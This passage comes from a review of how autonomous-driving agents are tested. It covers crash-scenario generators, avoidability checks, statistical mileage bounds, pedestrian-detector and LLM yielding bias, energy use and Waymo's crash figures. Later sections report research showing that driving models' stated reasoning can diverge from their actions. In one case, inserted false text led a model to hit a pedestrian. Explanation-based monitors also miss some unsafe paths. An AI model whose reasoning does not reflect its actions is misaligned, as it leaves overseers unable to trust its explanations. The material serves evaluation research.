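| Learning-to-Collide | 48.9% | 78.9% |
| AdvSim | 62.0% | 78.7% |
| Carla Scenario Generator | 67.0% | 77.3% |
| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | 73.4% | 81.1% |

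Discarding the scenarios that caused few crashes was bound to raise these rates. The same four agents then drove the remaining scenarios, each of which had already caused at least two of them to crash, so their average collision rate was very unlikely to be below 50 per cent. It was 75 per cent, which reflects the selection of scenarios as much as the agents' driving.

SafeBench's overall score combines ten metrics: four for safety, three for route-following and speed, and three for smooth, orderly driving. Xu and colleagues infer a trade-off between performance in ordinary traffic and in dangerous scenarios, because the agent with the best score in the former (0.833) had the worst in the latter (0.497). The evidence for this is weak, since they tested only four agents and the one that was worst in ordinary traffic was also second worst in dangerous scenarios. The agents were also small networks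 that received only four numbers as input, such as speed and whether a vehicle was ahead, so the results do not apply to current agents.

### The generators of 2026

Newer methods use language models and image-generation techniques to create the scenarios. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) divides the area around the ego vehicle into a nine-cell grid. A small language model plans the movements of two other cars, setting a speed and target cell for each car in six successive ten-second periods. When the collision rate stops improving, a stronger model reviews the results and suggests a new direction for the search.

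On a multi-lane CARLA map, with CARLA's built-in autopilot driving the ego vehicle, 90.8 per cent of the scenarios ended in a collision. PAFOT, which evolves scenarios with a genetic algorithm, reached 79.1 per cent, and ChatScene, which uses a language model without feedback, reached 64.0 per cent.

The stronger model's contribution is doubtful. In the faster of Ghazal and colleagues' two set-ups, scenarios written under its guidance led to a collision slightly less often than unguided ones (90.8 compared with 92.6 per cent). Ghazal and colleagues point out that guided scenarios produced more than 77 per cent of the collisions, but in the faster set-up they also made up 78 per cent of all scenarios.

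*CrashDiffuser* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the user specify whether the impact should be at the head, rear or side. The other vehicle hit its target in 50.3 per cent of cases on the first attempt and in 68.0 per cent within three. If every scene were equally easy and the attempts were independent, at least one of the three would succeed in 88 per cent of cases, so repeated attempts evidently keep failing in some scenes.

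Developers can also train agents on the failures they find. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes scenes that target a particular planner's weaknesses, found using a simplified copy of the planner. The table gives collision rates on NeuroNCAP before and after training on these scenes, and results from Theocharous and colleagues, whose scenes did not target a particular planner.

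| Agent | Training scenes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | Aimed at the planner | 28.0% | 12.2% |
| DiffusionDrive | Aimed at the planner | 37.5% | 19.2% |
| SparseDrive | CriticalScenes | 52.7% | 28.2% |
| UniAD | CriticalScenes | 66.7% | 65.2% |

SparseDrive started at 28.0 per cent in one study and 52.7 per cent in the other, on nominally the same benchmark. The set-ups must have differed, so only comparisons within a study are reliable. For UniAD, the rate of collisions with stationary cars fell from 33.1 to 23.1 per cent, but the rate of frontal collisions rose from 90.2 to 94.0 per cent.

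Training on general hostile scenes, not aimed at either planner, lowered SparseDrive's rate to 19.1 per cent and left DiffusionDrive's at 38.8 per cent. In that training, the agents also learned to follow a recorded path that did not react to the danger, so the comparison doesn't show how much the targeting itself helped.

### Unavoidable crashes and unrealistic opponents

A crash that no driver could have avoided is poor evidence against an agent. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) replay each generated crash with a reference driver in place of the agent, while the other car repeats its path exactly. If the reference driver avoids the collision, they attribute the crash to the agent. Their main reference driver is a mathematical model of the "careful and competent" driver in a United Nations regulation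 on automated lane keeping.

They compared their own generator, CARS, with three others, and also measured how often the other car exceeded limits on acceleration, jerk and cornering:

| Generator | Crashes the reference driver would avoid | Time steps with infeasible motion |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.4% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 73.1% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |

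Only about 7% of the crashes STRIVE finds count against the agent by this standard. CARS rewards the other car for approaching steadily, which gives a careful driver time to respond.

Whether a crash counts as avoidable depends on the reference model. Two alternatives to the main reference would have avoided 79.7 and 97.1 per cent of the CARS crashes, and all three models would have avoided the same 73.8 per cent. On roundabouts, the main reference avoided only 57.5 per cent of crashes, partly because it can brake but not steer away. The tests include no pedestrians or cyclists.

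If the reference driver takes over only shortly before the danger, the test also can't show whether better anticipation would have helped. Suppose the replay begins with the car passing a bus at 50 km/h and a pedestrian three metres ahead. The crash is then unavoidable, but a driver who had slowed down before reaching the bus might have stopped in time. An agent that drives too fast near places where people may appear could therefore cause many crashes that the test classifies as unavoidable.

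Ghazal and colleagues use a simpler test of avoidability. They look at the last two seconds before impact and call the crash avoidable if the ego vehicle had at least five metres of free space to one side at some moment, or if the clear distance ahead exceeded

d = v² / (2a) + 1.5 metres

where v is its speed and a is an assumed braking deceleration of 6.5 m/s². By this rule, 39.8 per cent of their crashes were avoidable with the autopilot set to 60 miles per hour, and 80.3 per cent at 48.

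The definition may account for part of that jump. At 60 miles per hour, d is 56.8 metres, but the car covers only 53.6 metres in two seconds. A collision with a stationary object straight ahead, with no room to swerve, therefore counts as unavoidable even if the object was visible long before. At 48 miles per hour, d is 36.9 metres and the car covers 42.9 metres in two seconds, so the same kind of collision counts as avoidable. The formula also does not include reaction time.

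Other teams try to avoid generating bad scenarios. *CCFM* (2026) criticises older search methods for overly aggressive manoeuvres and instead samples from a model of realistic traffic, constrained so that a chosen type of collision occurs. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, search for dangerous starting positions instead of manipulating how other drivers behave. Across 12 combinations of driving agents and traffic models, this produced more collisions that were the ego vehicle's fault. *KG-ASG* (2026) warns that multiple collisions in one scenario and unclear attribution can inflate a search method's reported success.

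### CCTest and the decision to wait or go

Critical configuration testing (CCTest) calculates in advance whether the ego vehicle has a safe option. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) applied it to InterFuser, TransFuser, LMDrive and MILE, whose network outputs control commands directly.

Take a crossing where the ego vehicle must yield. A second vehicle approaches from the side, and a third stands still beyond the crossing. The ego vehicle can safely wait if

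B(v) ≤ x_e

and can safely go if

u × T ≤ x_a and B(v′) ≤ x_f

Here, v is the ego vehicle's speed, x_e its distance from the crossing, and B(v) the distance it needs to stop. T is the time the ego vehicle needs to clear the crossing, and v′ is its speed when it does. The approaching vehicle is x_a away and travels at speed u without slowing down. The stationary vehicle is x_f beyond the crossing.

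CCTest varies the distances around critical values, where the right decision changes from waiting to going, and runs every case five times. For example, when InterFuser starts from rest at a 20-metre crossing, the critical value of x_a, the approaching vehicle's distance, is 24 metres. The approaching vehicle covers that distance at 5 m/s in the 4.8 seconds InterFuser needs to clear the crossing. If it is any closer, the ego vehicle should wait.

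| Agent | Merging | Changing lanes | Crossing with a yield sign | Crossing with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | Crashes near the critical distance | Crashes near the critical distance | Never yields safely | Mostly passes, but ignores red lights |
| MILE | Some crashes | Too cautious to change lanes | Never yields safely | Mostly passes, but ignores red lights |
| TransFuser | Some crashes; leaves the road | Too cautious to change lanes | Never yields safely | Always waits |
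| LMDrive | Some crashes; leaves the road | Too cautious to change lanes | Leaves its route or the road in most cases | Clears the junction too late or takes a wrong turn |

Li and colleagues had previously tested four modular agents in the same way. The overall failure rates were comparable, but three of the four modular agents could yield safely at the crossing.

All four end-to-end agents sometimes failed a case after passing a harder one. InterFuser, for example, merged safely in all five runs with a stationary car 80 metres ahead, but crashed in one of five runs when the car was 480 metres ahead. Li and colleagues treat such results as abnormal behaviour. Isolated failures like this one could also be due to chance. If InterFuser crashed in 2 per cent of all merges regardless of distance, single crashes would appear in scattered cases.

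The team also ran the four agents on four sets of routes under the rules of the first CARLA leaderboard. InterFuser, TransFuser and LMDrive had no merging collisions in those runs, and InterFuser and LMDrive had none at priority junctions. CCTest found collisions for all four agents in both situations. The leaderboard's traffic starts from random positions, so two vehicles seldom reach a junction at the critical moment. Its score also ignores fault, so the agent lost points even for the 25 of 104 collisions in ordinary traffic that background vehicles caused.

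CCTest also misses some failures. InterFuser and MILE did well in its traffic-light tests because these begin just as the light turns yellow, when driving on can be correct. A separate check showed that both agents drive through lights that are already red. The leaderboard had recorded this fault, along with missed stop signs, which CCTest doesn't test.

The agents' top speeds were 14 to 23 km/h, so the tests don't cover faster driving. CCTest also measures B(v) with the agent itself driving, so an agent that brakes late gets a longer stopping distance and therefore an easier test. CCTest can show that an agent makes bad decisions given its own abilities, but not that those abilities are good enough.

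### How many miles without a failure

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to drive and count. If failures occur independently at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After n miles without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n per mile (the "rule of three").

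*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, applies this reasoning to driverless cars. Human drivers in the US were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that driverless cars are no worse, testers would have to drive them about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour covers 21.9 million miles a year, so this would take 12.5 years.

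A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles at the death rate of human drivers, because random variation is too large until about 96 deaths have occurred.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so evidence about them accumulates faster, and records of deployed fleets already provide some. But a low injury rate only suggests a low death rate, and after a major software update there is less reason to count the miles driven before it.

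### Importance sampling

Simulated miles are cheaper, but most of them are uneventful too. Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the test and then corrects for having done so. The estimated failure probability is

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ I(x_i) × f(x_i) / q(x_i)

where x_i is the i-th tested scenario, and I(x_i) is 1 if the agent fails and 0 otherwise. The function f gives the probability of the scenario in real traffic, and q its probability in the test. The weight f/q reduces the influence of any failure that the test made artificially common.

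Suppose a pedestrian steps out on 1 in 10,000 occasions when a car passes a stopped bus, and the agent hits half of these pedestrians. The true collision probability is 0.00005 per pass. A thousand ordinary simulated passes would probably contain no pedestrian at all. If the test instead includes a pedestrian in half of the passes, there should be about 250 collisions. Each has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is

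250 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00005

The estimate has a standard error of about 5.5 per cent. Ordinary sampling would need about 6.7 million passes for the same precision, roughly 6,700 times as many as importance sampling needs here.

It can also give a precise but wrong estimate. Suppose a cyclist also swings out from behind the bus once in 10,000 passes, and the agent hits every one. The true collision probability is then 0.00015. If nobody thought of cyclists and the test includes them only at their natural frequency, a thousand passes have a 90 per cent chance of containing none. In that case the estimate stays at 0.00005, a third of the true value, and the standard error is too small to reveal the mistake.

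Xu and colleagues warn that classical importance sampling may consistently underestimate risk in complex systems, citing evidence from Arief and colleagues (2020). Arief and colleagues propose calculating an upper bound on the probability of failure when an accurate estimate isn't possible.

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation*, O'Kelly and colleagues (2018) reported estimates 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary sampling. Feng and colleagues (2023) achieved speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*). They began with a statistical model of how people drive and trained the surrounding vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres at selected moments. They removed the harmless moments, which make up most of traffic, from the training data so that the network learned only from the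 critical ones. They then corrected the crash rate using weights like those in the formula. The team also tested a real automated car on test tracks with simulated surrounding traffic.

A factor of 1,000 would reduce RAND's 275 million miles to 275,000, and a factor of 100,000 would reduce them to 2,750. These figures are only an illustration, because Feng and colleagues estimated crash rates rather than death rates, and the factor depends on the agent and the event. The estimate also depends on the accuracy of the traffic model. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the estimated rate of crashes caused by cutting in will be half the true rate.

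Most of the generators from 2025 and 2026 find crashes but do not estimate how likely they are. The prediction model in Geng and colleagues' method already assigns a probability to each of the 32 paths, so running all 32 and adding up the probabilities of those that end in a crash would estimate the crash risk for that scene. To trust the result, one would have to check that paths with a predicted probability of 1 per cent occur about 1 per cent of the time.

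### The coverage objection

Joseph Sifakis, a Turing Award winner and co-developer of CCTest, doubts that mileage can prove safety. In Xiao Yisi's interview *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, he argued that a US company's claim to have driven 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident means nothing unless the company shows how simulated miles relate to real ones and discloses the weather, roads and vehicle configuration.

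By the rule of three, 10 billion simulated miles without a death would put the death rate below 0.03 per 100 million miles, about 36 times lower than the rate for human drivers. This holds only if the simulated miles resemble a random sample of real ones. If no pedestrian in the simulator ever steps out from behind a bus, simulating another 10 billion miles will not test how the agent handles that danger.

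More fundamentally, Sifakis objects that driverless cars lack a coverage criterion, a way to show that the tests have included every relevant kind of danger. Testers of conventional software can measure, for example, what share of a program's branches their tests have executed. A neural network runs largely the same calculations for every image, so executing all of its code shows very little about how thorough the tests were. Sifakis estimates that driving involves about 15 manoeuvres. Engineers can verify each one separately, but they also have to verify the combinations, which is harder. Fifteen manoeuvres form 3,375 sequences of three, even without variations in weather, speed or other traffic.

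Sifakis is chief scientific adviser to an AI centre at CaoCao Mobility, a ride-hailing company that plans a fleet of 100,000 robotaxis by 2030 and favours the kind of step-by-step verification he recommends. His argument doesn't depend on this commercial connection, and he is right about simulated miles.

But he goes too far in claiming that without a coverage criterion there is no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe. Statistical evidence does not require a list of every danger. If a car drives 275 million representative real miles without a death, the rule of three gives an upper confidence bound on the combined rate of all fatal failures, including kinds nobody has imagined. Coverage criteria can also miss dangers. CCTest systematically covers the decision to wait or go, but it missed agents that drive through red lights.

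Recorded driving can also give a rough measure of coverage. Under the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is approximately the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of events. If a fleet has logged 10,000 hazardous events and 50 kinds have occurred only once, about 0.5 per cent of future hazards will be of a kind not yet logged. The estimate depends on how finely engineers divide events into kinds, and it doesn't measure how deadly the unseen kinds are.

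## Tests of fairness, explanation and energy use

An agent's collision rate, even when estimated accurately, is an average over everyone on the street, so it could fall while the risk to children rose. It also doesn't show why the agent acted as it did or how much electricity it used. Researchers have mostly tested fairness, explanation and energy use on a detector or a language model outside a moving car.

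### Whom pedestrian detectors miss

A pedestrian detector is a neural network that draws a box around each person in a camera image. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four sets of recordings. Two people labelled sex and age group by eye, and skin-tone labels already existed for one American set. The team counted a person as missed if none of a detector's boxes matched the labelled box closely enough. They left out people less than 50 pixels tall or largely hidden.

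| Group | People labelled | Missed, all images | Missed by day | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 19,524 | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 591 | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Male | 8,805 | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Female | 7,265 | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 2,724 | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 789 | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults, by 20 percentage points on average. Size is a likely reason, because children fill fewer pixels and the detectors tended to miss small figures. On average, the detectors missed lighter-skinned people slightly more often than darker-skinned people, but the difference was not statistically significant. By contrast, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 study in which detection was 2.8 per cent less precise for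 darker-skinned people in low light.

Darkness doubled the miss rate for adults. A gap of 3.4 points between the sexes also appeared, and six of the eight detectors missed women significantly more often than men at night. The difference between the miss rates for children and adults grew from 22.5 to 25.5 points in the dark, but their ratio fell from 2.2 to 1.7, so whether darkness made the age gap worse depends on the measure used. Each detector's night-time miss rate for children is a multiple of 1/71, so the dark images must have contained only 71 labelled children, which gives these rates a margin of error of about 11 points.

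Choosing a detector by its age gap alone can mean choosing one that is worse for both children and adults. CSP had the smallest gap of the eight detectors, 12.7 points, but it missed half of all children and 38 per cent of adults. Cascade RCNN had a larger gap, 21.4 points, but it missed 27 per cent of children and a still smaller share of adults.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested how posture affects detection, using eight detectors and 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. When something hid a hip, knee or ankle, the miss rate rose by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for a joint in the arm or shoulder and 5 for a part of the head. The miss rate for people seen from the side was 3 points higher than for people facing the car and 6 points higher than for people with their backs to it. These gaps remained when the team looked only at people more than 110 pixels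 tall.

People seen from the side are often crossing the road, and a parked car hides their legs first. This makes someone stepping out from behind the car especially easy to miss. The study has no age labels, so it can't show whether this affects children more, though a parked car does hide more of a short person.

### From a missed detection to a collision

A car's camera takes many images a second, so missing a person in one of them need not cause a collision. Li and colleagues' average miss rates are 44 per cent for children and 24 per cent for adults. If an agent had ten chances to detect someone and its misses were independent, it would miss about one child in 3,800 all ten times, and one adult in 1.8 million. Both risks would be tiny, but the child's would be more than 400 times the adult's, compared with about twice for a single image. Real misses are not independent, because a child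 in a dark coat is almost as hard to see in the next image. If a person missed in one image were always missed in all ten, the risks would stay at 44 and 24 per cent.

Speed also affects whether a car can stop for children as well as adults. A person of height H at distance d appears kH/d pixels tall in the image, where k is a constant of the camera. If k is 2,000 and the detector needs 50 pixels, it can detect a 1.75-metre adult from up to 70 metres away and a 1.10-metre child from up to 44 metres. With a one-second reaction time and braking at 7 m/s², a car needs 28 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 57 metres from 80 km/h. It can therefore stop for both at 50 km/h but only for the adult at 80 km/h.

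Other parts of the agent can shrink the gap in detection between adults and children or make it irrelevant. A lidar may detect a child whom the camera missed, and a planner may slow down near a school. An agent that detects obstacles but fails to brake, as UniAD did in NeuroNCAP, would hit both adults and children.

Still images cannot show how much the detection gap leads to a difference in collision rates. A closed-loop test could measure this by pairing routes, as Fail2Drive does, and changing only the pedestrian, from an adult to a child.

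### Bias in the decision to yield

Bias can also enter after detection, when an agent decides whether to give way. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites American research in which Black pedestrians waited 32 per cent longer than white ones for drivers to yield. The team tested the kind of language models that some researchers want to use for driving decisions.

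Qwen-3-VL, a vision-language model, described street photographs in which a pedestrian was about to cross. Researchers checked and edited the descriptions by hand and kept 3,157 of them. They then added a detail about the pedestrian and asked each language model whether the car should stop. Qwen-3 answered that it should in 92 per cent of cases when the text didn't mention the pedestrian's sex, but in 61 per cent when it described the pedestrian as female. For a "paralysed" pedestrian the rate was 10 per cent. Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o nearly always answered that the car should stop, with much smaller differences between groups. The result for "paralysed" is hard to interpret because the word also changes the physical situation, and a model may infer that the person can't step into the road.

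The team could not change the person in a photograph while keeping the scene the same, so they had each model guess the pedestrian's characteristics and compared its decisions across those guesses. They used only images where the model had already answered that the person meant to cross and that the car needed to stop. Qwen-2.5-VL chose to stop for 7 per cent of the people it classed as "fair white" and for none it classed as dark-skinned. But the four models' median stopping rates were only 1 to 30 per cent, so the models often recommended driving on after answering that the car needed to stop, which is a more basic fault than bias.

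These were general-purpose models answering questions, not driving, and they had no planner or safety rules to catch a bad answer. Yoldas and colleagues argue that developers should run such tests before using these models in vehicles, which seems sensible given how much the results varied between models.

### Explanations in fog, noise and darkness

Engineers could investigate failures, and perhaps catch them as they happen, using the reasons that vision-language-action models state, but only if those reasons are reliable. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested how reliable the reasons stated by Alpamayo R1 remain when the camera images get worse. Alpamayo R1 is a 10-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, which employs both researchers.

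Priyadershi and Frtunikj ran the model on the original images from 1,996 recorded driving scenarios and on the same images under eight disturbances: four strengths of random pixel noise, two changes of brightness and two densities of simulated fog. Each time, the model produced a short explanation and a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds. They counted an explanation as changed if even one word differed from the original, but 98.9 per cent of the changed explanations had a different action or object. In one case, "keep distance to the lead vehicle" changed to a statement that nothing needed attention.

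The table also shows how a changed explanation would work as an alarm for a path that has moved a long way.

| Condition | Average error from recorded path | Explanation changed | Path moved beyond threshold | Moved paths caught | Other paths falsely flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 2.00 m | – | – | – | – |
| Noise, level 10 | 2.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% | 78.7% | 4.1% |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% | 76.5% | 3.7% |
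| Too bright | 2.06 m | 31.9% | 34.7% | 72.8% | 10.2% |
| Too dark | 2.06 m | 39.0% | 51.7% | 63.5% | 12.8% |
| Noise, level 30 | 2.07 m | 35.0% | 48.5% | 60.1% | 11.3% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% | 60.0% | 10.2% |
| Noise, level 50 | 2.16 m | 45.4% | 61.0% | 62.4% | 18.9% |
| Noise, level 70 | 2.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% | 63.3% | 27.1% |

Across all 15,968 comparisons, the path moved 21.8 metres on average when the explanation changed and 4.1 metres when it stayed the same, a ratio of 5.3. The correlation between a changed explanation and the size of the movement was 0.53 across individual cases and 0.99 across the averages for the eight disturbances.

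*Lost in Fog* calculates the 21.8 metres by adding the squared movements of all 64 points and taking the square root of the sum, so the figure is larger than the typical movement of one point. Dividing by √64, or 8, gives a typical movement per point of 2.7 metres when the explanation changes and 0.5 metres when it does not. Priyadershi and Frtunikj write that a movement above their 5-metre threshold is enough to leave several lanes at highway speed, but by this calculation the threshold corresponds to a typical movement of about 0.6 metres per point. The ratio between the changed and unchanged cases is still 5.3.

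In the dark images, more than half of the paths moved enough to cross the alarm's threshold, yet the average error rose by only about 5 centimetres. The alarm therefore detects that the plan has changed, but not whether the new path is worse or more dangerous. Errors grew most when the car had to stop at a signal or follow another vehicle, situations in which a small average increase can hide serious failures.

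Random sampling may account for part of the link between the text and the path. The model draws random numbers to choose its words, and probably also to generate its path. Each run starts from the same seed, but a sentence of a different length could use a different number of them, and the path would then start from different noise. Rerunning undisturbed images with several seeds would show how much the text and path vary together by chance.

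The model planned better paths when it also produced an explanation. When the researchers cut its text to a single token, roughly one word, the average error rose from 2.06 to 2.33 metres. The reasoning may have helped, or the model may have done worse only because it had been trained with text and now had almost none.

### Why a plausible reason need not be the cause

An image of a pedestrian can lead a driving model to write "slow down" and, through separate calculations, to plan a slower path. The text and the path then agree, although neither affected the other. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, describes designs in which both come from the same visual features and the path doesn't explicitly depend on the text. To find out whether the text affects the path, researchers have to change the text while keeping the images the same.

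In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained versions of one model with different inputs and tested them on nuPlan scenes in which other traffic followed its recorded paths.

| Version | Closed-loop score over 3 seconds |
|---|---|
| Cameras, reasoning, and text on the car's motion and route | 92.4 |
| Same, with a contradictory decision put into the reasoning | 92.2 |
| Trained without reasoning | 92.6 |
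| Trained without reasoning or cameras | 92.5 |
| Trained with cameras and reasoning, but no motion or route data | 79.2 |

The model evidently planned by continuing the car's recent motion. When the team mirrored the sideways part of that motion, the planned path went the opposite way in every sample they inspected, while the written reasoning still supported the correct turn. Like the camera-free agent's result on HUGSIM, this result also counts against the test.

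Agreement between a model's text and its actions can be misleading even in full driving tests. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran Orion and two Alpamayo models in CARLA for *VLADriveBench*. Orion's stated intention matched its action in 74 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the situation. But the text influenced Orion's driving regardless of its meaning. When the team replaced Orion's reasoning with a text that made it brake, shuffling the words of that text had almost the same effect, and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect.

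Alpamayo-1.5's driving matched its own generated text less often, but still changed with the meaning of that text. On an empty road, inserting text about a car ahead reduced the distance it travelled in 5.9 seconds by 20 metres. This sensitivity can be dangerous. When a pedestrian was near the kerb, the model always stopped without inserted text, but hit the pedestrian in all four trials with inserted text describing the road as clear. The false text made no difference when a stopped car filled the lane.

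Nguyen and colleagues call this a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness. If the car's driving depends on its stated reasons, a false reason can make it hit someone. A car that drives independently of its stated reasons is protected from bad ones, but its explanations are useless for finding out why it crashed. The effects on Alpamayo-1.5 are probably upper limits, because the model was trained on real images and may have relied more on text when given CARLA's unfamiliar graphics.

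Real images do seem to weaken the effect. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning of four models on recorded drives and compared the effect with that of blanking out the cameras. Changing the meaning of Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning moved its path at most 19 per cent as much as blanking the cameras did. For Orion and AutoVLA, changing the meaning had on average only 3 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras, while deleting the text or replacing it with dots had 16 per cent.

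Manalu and colleagues also found that when Alpamayo-1.5's stated plan was to move left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. AutoVLA's path matched its stated plan in 187 of 202 scenes, but these came from a different set. The figure for Alpamayo-1.5 may understate how often its path matched its plan, because a car that moves slightly left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right.

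Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, accounted for bends by judging paths relative to the lane. They checked 150 pairs of explanations and paths from Alpamayo-1.5 by hand. A third of the explanations were unreliable, mostly because the images did not support what they described. Among the 100 pairs with reliable explanations, 26 paths did not follow the explanation. Seven of those 26 were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that did. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning sign, but the team chose the scenes for variety, so the percentages don't describe ordinary driving.

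Developers can train a model so that its stated reasons agree with its path, but agreement is necessary, not sufficient, for those reasons to explain how it chose the path. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) point out that a model could give perfectly consistent reasons and still compute its path without using them. They checked 200 samples from the Alpamayo family and found that further training often improved the path while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. *Commit2Drive* (2026) notes that most existing methods encourage consistency, and that guarantees come mainly from rule-based software outside the model.

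### Whether an agent recognises its limits

In the *Lost in Fog* tests, Alpamayo R1's explanations described the lane ahead as clear with the same confidence whether the images were clean or badly degraded.

A driving agent may also stop without recognising that its environment is unfamiliar. On one empty suburban route in CARLA, Alpamayo-1.5 got stuck in all four of Nguyen and colleagues' trials, and its text mentioned speed bumps and animals that weren't there. It stopped because of these imaginary obstacles and showed no sign of having recognised an unfamiliar environment.

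External alarms are an alternative, but the one in *Lost in Fog* compares each image with a clean copy, which a car in fog doesn't have. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing explanations from one moment to the next, or training a small network to predict trouble from the text. They have not yet tested either idea.

False alarms could make such a system unusable. Overall, the alarm caught 65 per cent of the paths that had moved beyond the threshold and flagged 10 per cent of the others. In the test, 83 per cent of its alarms were correct, but only because 44 per cent of the paths had moved that far. Suppose that in ordinary driving one plan in 1,000 is bad. Out of 100,000 plans, the alarm would catch 65 of the 100 bad ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, or roughly one every second if the system makes ten plans a second.

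Yu and colleagues also report that their monitor often raised false alarms and could not have caught some unsafe paths, because those paths matched their explanations. Both studies measured whether an alarm sounds at the right time, but neither let the alarm slow the car or call a remote operator, so the results don't show whether the car would have ended up somewhere safe. Testing this requires closed-loop runs that count needless stops as well as missed dangers, and a score that, unlike CARLA's, does not penalize a sensible stop.

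### Computing energy

The S-RAF results implied that three older agents drew between 101 and 258 watts, which is little for one car but significant across a large fleet. Sudhakar, Sze and Karaman (2023), in *Data Centers on Wheels*, estimated that a billion driverless cars, each running an 840-watt computer for an hour a day, would cause about as many emissions as all the world's data centres did at the time. Those computers would use about 307 terawatt-hours a year, or about 94 if each drew 258 watts.

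Robotaxis run for more hours a day than private cars. A fleet of 100,000, each with an 840-watt computer running 16 hours a day, would use about 0.5 terawatt-hours a year for computing. At an average speed of 30 km/h, each computer would use 28 watt-hours per kilometre, on top of the 150 to 200 watt-hours an electric car typically needs to move.

Larger models make this harder. In the *Lost in Fog* tests, Alpamayo R1 took 8 to 15 seconds per scene on a data-centre graphics card. If each card drew 300 watts, producing one plan every second would take 8 to 15 cards and 2.4 to 4.5 kilowatts. That was research code, and a version built for a car would have to be far more efficient. Yoldas and colleagues mostly tested models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, partly because larger ones are difficult to run in a vehicle.

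An agent takes time and electricity to write out its reasons, so developers have an incentive to shorten or drop them. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* warns that a faster model may keep the better driving it gained from training on explanations but lose the link between its reasoning and its actions. An energy target could therefore make an agent's actions harder to investigate after a crash.

### One evaluation or several

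Omeiza and colleagues want robustness, transparency and sustainability assessed together, and Yoldas and colleagues want vehicle evaluation to include bias tests. A practical reason for this is that developers work on what a leaderboard measures and can easily skip a separate fairness test.

A combined score lets a high score on one property make up for a low score on another. Suppose one agent gets 60 out of 100 for avoiding collisions and 90 each for fairness, explanation and energy use, while a second gets 90 for avoiding collisions and 70 for each of the rest. The first agent has the higher average, 82.5 against 75, though it is worse at avoiding collisions. Comfort similarly accounted for most of the difference between two agents' SafeDriving Scores in Safe2Drive. Even a single score for explanation would hide the fact that Orion does well on agreement and Alpamayo-1.5 on cause.

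It makes more sense to test all of these properties but report the results separately, because they affect harm in different ways. An unequal miss rate changes the probability of failure, p(s), in situations with children, so the safety estimate should include it and give a separate collision rate for each group. Explanations reduce harm only if an engineer or a monitor acts on them, so the test should measure how many failures that prevents. Electricity use can help in choosing between agents that are already safe enough, but saving electricity should never justify a higher risk of hitting someone.

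## Records of deployed driverless vehicles

The designers of a simulated test choose how often each danger arises, while a driverless fleet encounters dangers as often as they occur in traffic. The fleet's crash record therefore directly measures harm per mile on public roads, including harm from dangers that no designer thought of. But the record gives only a total, so a low crash rate doesn't show whether the cars handle hidden pedestrians well or have rarely encountered one. Nobody can replay a street crash with a different agent, either.

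### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. On its Safety Impact page, Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same places. A crash counts even if another driver caused it.

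| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human baseline, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

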